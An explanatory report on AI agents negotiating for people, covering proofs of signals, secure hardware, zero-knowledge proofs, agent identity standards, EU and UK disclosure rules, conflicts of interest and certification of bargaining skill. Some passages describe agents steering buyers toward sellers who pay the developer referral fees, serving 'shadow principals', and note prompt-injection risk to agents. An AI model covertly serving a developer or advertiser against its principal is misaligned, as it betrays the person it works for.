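In one of Xie's examples, scaled up to dollars, an item is worth either $100 or $300 to the buyer, with equal probability. The seller's agent receives a high or low signal that is right 78% of the time, and the buyer's agent receives one that is right 72% of the time. If the buyer's signal is low, its agent estimates the value at $156. The agent requires a 20% share of the estimated value, so it will pay up to about $125. If the seller proves that its own signal was high, the buyer's estimate rises to about $216 and its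 maximum price to about $173.

Evidence of a signal can therefore justify a higher price. It adds nothing if the buyer can already infer the signal, for example because the seller charges a high price only when its signal is high. It also doesn't prove that the item is worth $300, since even a genuine signal can be wrong.

Evidence that a seller's agent followed its rule can make the buyer less defensive. Xie gives a numerical example in which the seller can either let its agent choose the most profitable price or restrict it to one that all buyers would accept. The buyer can require either 5% or 25% of the estimated value. Without evidence, the seller leaves its agent unrestricted and the buyer requires 25%. With evidence, the seller accepts the restriction and the buyer requires only 5%. The seller's payoff rises by 29%, before subtracting the cost of providing the evidence.

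This example shows that such an outcome is possible, but not that it is common. In both cases, the buyer prefers one policy over the other only very slightly. Xie also assumes that evidence multiplies the long-term benefit of the seller's restraint by five.

Sellers may provide too little evidence because they don't receive all the benefits. A seller won't supply a proof that costs $3 and brings in no extra sales, even if it would save the buyer $5 in checking costs. Sellers can also provide too much evidence, since proving a high signal may let them charge more for an item the buyer would have bought anyway. The cost of the proof is then wasted.

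Other evidence concerns an agent's authority and the data it used. Xie notes that Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses signed records of what the customer wants and what is in the cart. These records can help establish that a purchase was authorised, but they don't show what the item is worth to the customer or whether the price is fair.

### Secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs

Before relying on a proof, a buyer has to decide whom to trust. Mittal acknowledges that an independent tester may just become the new party to trust. A tester can reduce this problem by publishing its test, the random seed and a signed record of the results, so that others can repeat the work. But a provider could pay the tester to choose favourable tasks, repeating tests costs money, and some abilities are hard to test cheaply. A buyer that trusts no tester can still run its own tests and learn from the results.

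Secure hardware lets a counterparty check which program is running, but not how well it performs. The processor keeps the program and its data in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of memory that the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change. The processor calculates a hash, a short fingerprint of the program, and signs it with a key protected by the chip. The counterparty checks that the key belongs to a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches that of the program it expects.

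In the car sale, the fingerprint could cover the model's weights and an instruction to refuse any price above $32,000. The buyer could load its other private instructions separately. The dealership would then have evidence that the agent was running under the $32,000 rule, provided that nothing loaded separately could override it. This would make the buyer's commitment more believable without revealing the rest of the mandate.

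The dealership would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and design. It would also have to know what the approved program does, which is difficult if the program is a large language model. And the buyer could start a second agent with a higher limit if the first failed to get a deal.

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) makes a stronger claim for hardware, proposing a system that it says can prove that an agent reasoned from "authentic, untampered ground truth". Hardware can help show that nobody altered the data after it entered the protected memory, but someone could have entered a false service record in the first place.

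A zero-knowledge proof lets one party prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. Suppose a seller says two sealed samples are different, but the buyer can't tell them apart. The buyer hides them, swaps them or leaves them as they were, and asks the seller which it did. A seller that can't tell them apart has a 50% chance of guessing correctly each time, and less than a one-in-a-million chance of doing so 20 times in a row. The buyer becomes convinced the samples differ without learning how.

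Digital versions do this with calculations. A firm first publishes a commitment, a scrambled version of a number that it can't later change without being caught. It can then prove, for example, that the number is below $50 without revealing it. A seller could also prove that it calculated a price by applying its committed rule to committed data. Xie suggests that a protocol could check whether an offer exceeded a buyer's committed limit without revealing the limit.

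A zero-knowledge proof relies on secure cryptography and correct software, but not on trust in a chip manufacturer. Proving that a simple pricing formula was applied correctly is usually practical. Proving every calculation in a large language model takes much more computing than running the model, so a firm might prove only that the final price passed a simple check.

Neither technology can show that the committed information was true. A seller, for example, can apply its promised rule to invented data. To prevent this, a trusted source would have to sign the original information, as a garage might sign a service record. Each additional step is another chance for the evidence to fail. In a simple formula that Xie uses, if evidence covers 90% of what matters about each of three things (an agent's authority, its data and how it followed its rule), the combined coverage is only about 73%.

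### Letting an agent inspect information and forget it

Information is hard to sell because buyers want to see it before they pay, but once they have seen it they no longer need to buy it. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem, often called Arrow's information paradox. *Conditional Recall* (2025) illustrates it with a spy who wants to sell a list of names. The buyer could read the list and refuse to pay, unless the buyer can commit to taking a pill that erases the memory of the names.

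An AI agent can inspect information before buying it and then forget whatever it doesn't buy. *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) presents a simulated market called the Information Bazaar. A buyer's agent posts a question and a budget, and sellers' agents reply with passages of text and their prices. The buyer's agent reads the most relevant passages and decides which to buy. The market then deletes the rest from the agent's memory, so the agent's answer to its principal is based only on the passages it bought.

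The researchers stocked the market with 725 research papers about language models and wrote questions that particular passages could answer. They compared agents that could read the passages before buying with agents that saw only the paper and section titles. Reading first made GPT-4 about 17 percentage points more likely to buy only the passage the question was based on. The increase was about 18 points for Llama 2 70B and 5 points for GPT-3.5.

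Inspection also improved the final answers of Llama 2 agents that spent the same amount, as judged by GPT-4. Without inspection, answers stopped improving after agents had spent about $50. In a check of 50 judgments, GPT-4 agreed with two human judges about as often as the humans agreed with each other.

The sellers in this market were simple search programs with fixed prices, and the passages came from real papers. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the agents would resist an invented report or a prompt injection hidden in a passage. An agent can check that a passage answers a question by reading it, but can't confirm that the answer is true that way.

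*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) points out that inspecting a passage doesn't remove the information asymmetry if the agent lacks related facts that would change its decision. For example, a report about a supplier's excellent safety record may look worth buying to an agent that hasn't seen a later report of an accident. The paper proposes a recursive form of inspection to address this.

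Sellers need assurance that the agent forgets. In the Information Bazaar, Rahaman and colleagues controlled the market and could delete the agent's memory, but a firm that runs its own agent could save a copy before deleting it. Running the agent on secure hardware could provide evidence that it deleted the passages and sent nothing else out.

Even if an agent perfectly deletes what it inspected, its decision whether to buy can reveal information. Suppose a principal tells its agent to buy a report on a supplier only if the report predicts a strike. If the agent returns without the report, the principal learns for free that the report predicts no strike. A seller could avoid giving this information away by charging for each inspection, but the buyer would then have to pay before knowing whether the report was useful.

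## Rules on agent identity, disclosure and conflicts of interest

Signed records and secure hardware can prove some facts about an agent, but they help a counterparty only if agents provide such proof. As of December 2026, few rules require them to. Most existing rules protect people who might not realise they are dealing with an AI, and are much less useful when both sides are agents.

### Who is acting

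In February 2026, NIST, the US government's standards agency, asked for comments on a possible project about agent identity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes adapting standards that companies already use to control access to their systems. One is OAuth, which lets a person give a program limited permission to act for them.

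Suppose a restaurant's agent orders from a supplier's website. The restaurant's owner signs in and gives the agent limited permission, such as to spend up to $5,000 this month. A server that the supplier trusts then gives the agent a token, which is a signed digital record of that permission. The supplier checks each order against the token and refuses any the token doesn't cover. The agent never sees the owner's password, and the owner can cancel the permission later.

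Such a token can show the supplier who owns the agent and what the owner has authorised. It doesn't identify the model or show how well the agent bargains. Most of the mandate also stays private, but the permission itself can reveal too much. If the car buyer's token allowed the agent to spend up to $35,000, the dealership could read the buyer's reservation price from it. The buyer could authorise $50,000 and put the real limit in the agent's private instructions, but the token would then no longer stop the agent from overpaying. Alternatively, the agent could negotiate without authority to buy and receive a token for the exact price once the two sides agree. Until then, the dealership would have no assurance that the buyer would honour the deal.

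Booth and colleagues also ask whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or last only for one task. A fixed identity makes it harder for a dishonest agent to return under a new name. But it lets counterparties build a record of how the agent concedes, which could help them estimate its principal's price limits.

OpenID Connect, another standard that NIST is considering, offers a partial solution because it can give each website a different identifier for the same user. If agents were identified this way, two suppliers couldn't easily match their records, but the issuer could still trace an agent that cheated. Each supplier would still keep its own history with the agent, and a good record with one supplier wouldn't help the agent with the next unless the issuer passed it on.

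NIST's project would start with agents used inside a firm, such as those that manage calendars, analyse security data or write software. It would at first exclude external agents from untrusted sources, such as an unknown buyer's agent contacting a dealership. Later phases may cover agents that deal with the public. NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative is broader. It aims to help agents from different developers work together securely, but NIST can't force private firms to adopt the resulting standards.

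Shops and card networks set their own rules for admitting agents. Walmart admits outside agents under its own terms, while Amazon blocks some of them. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, approved agents sign their requests so that a shop can distinguish them from other bots. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives a registered agent its own payment token instead of the customer's card number. These systems help prevent fraud, but they don't check whether the agent got a good price, so a payment is still valid if a weak agent overpays by 10%.

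A report on AI agents in finance, described by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, calls for separate identities for the principal and the agent. The principal's digital identity would show who granted the authority, and the "Agent ID" would show which agent was acting, for whom and with what authority. Keeping them separate would let a firm block one faulty agent without shutting out its owner, who may have several others. As with the OAuth token, a counterparty would learn nothing from these identities about the agent's skill.

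### Whether it is an AI and what it may do

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the start date for this duty, and the European Commission's 2025 proposal to delay other parts of the Act did not change it. If a buyer's agent messages a human salesperson at a dealership, the salesperson must be able to tell that it is an AI. If the dealership also uses an agent, there is no person in the conversation to inform. A person who does get the notice learns only that the counterparty is an AI, not who owns it, which model it uses or what authority it has to buy.

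In Britain, a similar duty follows from general consumer law, which the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) helps enforce. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026) advises businesses to tell customers that they are using an AI agent if this might affect the customers' decisions, and not to overstate what the agent can do. A business is responsible for its agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company built the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

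The March guidance covers businesses dealing with customers, but it doesn't discuss customers who use their own agents. Suppose a dealership's agent falsely tells a buyer's agent that a car has never been in an accident. The dealership is responsible for the statement, but the buyer may never see it and may have let the agent decide whether to buy. A court would then have to decide whether misleading the agent counts as misleading the buyer. Consumer law generally wouldn't apply to a deal between two companies, so the misled company would have to rely on the contract or the ordinary law on false statements.

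British financial regulation comes closer to covering cases that involve two agents. *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) on November 24, sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that firms should prepare for customers who use agents. They should work out how to establish that they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. They should also consider whether to accept payments that an agent orders, and who would be liable if something went wrong.

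These expectations build on the Consumer Duty, which requires financial firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to their customers. A bank owes this duty to the customer, so it should still apply when the bank's agent deals only with the customer's agent. But the FCA leaves firms to decide how to recognise agents and check their permissions. If every bank develops its own method, an agent will need a different credential for each bank.

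The FCA's guidance followed a joint statement by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which is made up of the CMA, the FCA and Britain's data protection and communications regulators. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), published on October 30, explains how existing law applies to personal AI agents and how the regulators will work together as use of these agents grows. On November 16, the DRCF (2026) sent ministers a letter setting out what the regulators expect of firms that bring such agents to market.

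The regulators had already agreed in March that existing law applies to AI agents. But the DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a discussion paper that doesn't set policy, acknowledges that it can be hard to establish who is responsible when several agents interact and one error leads to another. Its suggestions include mapping which agents depend on which others and setting clear thresholds for when an agent must ask a person. In a car purchase, for example, a buyer could let the agent settle the delivery date but require it to ask before agreeing to a price.

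### Whose side the agent is on

A credential can prove that an agent acts for a particular buyer, but not that it acts only for that buyer. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) uses the term "shadow principals" for developers, platforms, advertisers and others whose interests may also shape what an agent does. They can influence the agent through its model's training or the information it retrieves. The user may believe they alone control the agent and so see no reason to take precautions.

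Suppose the developer of the car buyer's agent receives 3% of the price from any dealership that has signed a referral agreement. On a $33,000 car, the developer would receive $990. If the agent bargained badly and paid $34,800, the buyer would pay $1,800 more, but the developer would earn only $54 more. A developer that cared at all about keeping its customers would have little reason to make the agent bargain badly.

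Referral fees are more likely to affect which sellers an agent considers than how hard it bargains with them, at least when the fee is a small share of the price. If a second dealership offers the same car for $32,500 but pays no fee, an agent that steers the buyer to the first dealership earns its developer $990, and the buyer pays $500 more. The buyer will probably not notice, having seen only the offer that the agent recommended.

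Existing rules cover some of this. For example, the CMA says that a comparison service whose AI agent looks for the cheapest deal should disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks the results and any links with suppliers. In finance, Albu reports that arranging credit may require authorisation, and that a company can't avoid this by calling itself a technology provider. A shopping assistant that arranged the buyer's car loan might therefore need the FCA's permission. The DRCF warns that undisclosed partnerships may shape what an agent does and suggests that disclosure might help consumers.

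A buyer who is told about a referral fee still doesn't know whether it changed the agent's choice. A better check would be to run the same search many times with the fee attached to different dealerships and see whether the recommendations change with it. Few buyers could do this, since they don't control the referral agreements. A regulator or an independent tester could, if the developer gave them access.

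Buyers with enough money and skill can also build their own agents or adapt an open model, which gives them more control over whom the agent serves. Stocker and Lehr point out that other users depend on ready-made agents and can do little beyond changing the agents' instructions. They also expect some advertising money to move from websites to AI developers as agents take over product searches from people, which would give developers more reason to accept payments from sellers.

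### One developer on both sides

In Project Deal, Anthropic wrote each agent's instructions from its principal's interview with Claude, so the company had both sides' instructions in every sale. This did little harm in a market where colleagues sold one another things like used bikes. In a commercial market, a developer could be in the same position whenever a buyer and a seller both used its models. It could then give one side almost the whole surplus by revealing the other side's price limit.

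The American Bar Association's model rules, which most US states follow closely, bar a lawyer from representing both sides of a negotiation if their interests are fundamentally opposed. If the two sides mostly want the same thing, one lawyer may act for both, but only with each client's informed consent, confirmed in writing. A conflict for one lawyer usually extends to everyone in the same firm, because colleagues can share files and all have a stake in the firm's income.

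The rule for law firms would be very restrictive if applied literally to AI developers. Nearly all widely used agents run on the models of three companies, so a buyer's agent and a seller's agent will often run on the same company's models. Two copies of a model also don't automatically share information, because each receives only its own instructions and messages. In that respect they are more like two lawyers who trained at the same university than two partners in a firm. The conflict comes mainly from the access the developer may have to both sides' information through its servers and staff, and from any payment it receives from one side.

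Banks face a similar problem and usually solve it by separating their staff. An investment bank may be advising a company on a secret takeover while the bank's traders buy and sell that company's shares. US law requires securities firms to have written policies to prevent the misuse of inside information. Banks therefore restrict who can open the deal files and keep lists of shares that their traders mustn't trade. A developer could likewise encrypt each principal's instructions separately, limit which employees can read them and record every access.

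But training can carry information past such a barrier. If a developer trained its next model on thousands of negotiations by one supplier's agents, the model might learn what that supplier usually accepts. A buyer's agent running on the new model could then benefit, even if no employee had looked at a file. To prevent this, the developer would have to keep negotiation records out of training, or at least get both principals' permission to use them. Outsiders can't easily check whether a developer has kept a promise to do so.

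The developer can also favour one side without passing on any secrets. In the supply-contract experiment, a buyer would gain over $1,100 more on a high-demand contract if Qwen3-Max represented both sides than if GPT-5.2 did. A marketplace that gave both sides the same model to be fair would in effect be choosing which side gained. For this kind of conflict, it would be useful to disclose how the model divides the surplus when it represents both sides.

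Anthropic has been consulting law firms about how agents should represent people, according to a Financial Times story summarised in October in *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026). Two people familiar with the discussions told the newspaper that the company wanted to understand how lawyers pursue a client's interests while respecting the need for a reasonable outcome. Anthropic was also considering how often an agent should check with its principal during a negotiation. Colliander compares the company's idea of a signed mandate to a power of attorney. Anthropic declined to comment. In April, it had said that the legal and policy frameworks for AI that makes deals on people's behalf didn't yet exist.

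Lawyers' rules would give an agent more room to bluff than many users might expect. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers from making false statements of material fact to the other side. But under an official comment on the rule, statements about what settlement a client would accept ordinarily don't count as statements of material fact. By that convention, the Claude seller that refused to go below $2.30 for a loaf of bread, when its true minimum was $1.32, probably did nothing wrong. Lying about when the bread was baked would have broken the rule.

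An agent that also looks after the other side may serve its own principal slightly less well. In Project Swap, half the agents were told to be ruthless, while the other half were told to help everyone get a book they liked as well as serving their own principal. According to Colliander, the ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. But people in that market were exchanging books they wanted to give away. When agents negotiate a price, the principal loses every dollar conceded to the counterparty, so developers that train their agents to be fair should disclose this to users.

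### Disclosing the model or testing the results

Colliander reports that upgrading an agent from Haiku to Opus in Project Swap improved its results about six times as much as making it ruthless did. People in Project Deal didn't notice when they had the weaker model, so requiring providers to tell principals which model represents them seems an obvious remedy.

However, a model's name or price is only a rough guide to how well it bargains. Qwen3-Max was Alibaba's flagship but bargained poorly as a seller, and a firm could not have learned this from a label such as "premium". A provider that updates its agents every few weeks would also soon make any published comparison obsolete.

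Testing what agents achieve would be more informative. In the Project Swap report, Anthropic's researchers point out that US stockbrokers have to seek the best available price for their clients, and that brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. They suggest that AI agents may need similar certification, plus a test of whether the agent has understood its client. Stocker and Lehr likewise argue that regulators can't design or enforce good rules without a way to measure the results of bargaining between agents. The finance report that Addleshaw Goddard describes includes records of what the agent could see about products, prices and counterparties, and of whether it achieved what its principal wanted. With both kinds of record, an auditor could begin to tell whether an agent bargained badly or lacked information.

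Testing an agent's bargaining skill needn't be expensive. Suppose an agent's share of the surplus typically varies by about 25 percentage points from one negotiation to the next. A tester would need about 390 negotiations with each of two agents to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between them at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a 1-point difference would take about 9,800 with each. Researchers have already run simulations of that size. A family that buys a car every few years makes too few purchases to learn as much on its own.

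Testing whether an agent understands its principal costs more than testing its bargaining skill, because it requires real people. Anthropic needed every participant in Project Swap to rank ten books, and a test based on books would reveal little about how well an agent understands what someone needs in a car or a job. But a regulator that tested only bargaining skill to save money would have missed the main problem in the Project Swap market, which was how little the agents knew about their principals.

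A published score could also encourage developers to build agents that bargain too hard. If the score measured only an agent's share of the surplus in completed deals, developers could raise it by training agents to demand more and close fewer deals, like one of the sellers that Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained. Two such agents would lose gains that less demanding agents would have shared. A better score would count failed deals as zero and also report how often an agent accepts a loss or reveals its principal's limit.

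Developers can object that naming an agent's model helps attackers, since some models resist prompt injections much better than others. A website can already identify many models by watching them for a while, but a label would let a dishonest seller do so immediately. This is a good reason to withhold the exact model from counterparties, but not from the agent's own principal or from an auditor who keeps it confidential.

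Trade secrets are also a weaker objection to testing than to publishing how an agent works. A tester can give an agent invented price limits and record the results without seeing the model's weights or the firm's instructions. The transcripts might reveal a firm's bargaining methods, such as its opening offers and how quickly it concedes, so the tester would have to keep them private and publish only the scores. Some firms may not want customers to know whose model they have built on. They could publish scores for the finished product without naming the model's developer. Those scores would be more useful to customers than scores for the model alone, since the instructions and tools also affect the results.

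Certifying only good agents could still expose the weakest ones, because a seller would treat a missing certificate as a sign of weakness and might open with a higher price. Requiring every agent to meet a minimum standard before it can spend money would avoid this, although it would raise costs for small providers. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School, who led the study of more than 180,000 negotiations, told the Financial Times that powerful models could give negotiating skill to people who have never been able to afford a representative. But she said the gap in bargaining power could grow if the strongest agents go mainly to those with the most resources. With certification, people would know that their agent is weak, but they would still have to pay for a better one.
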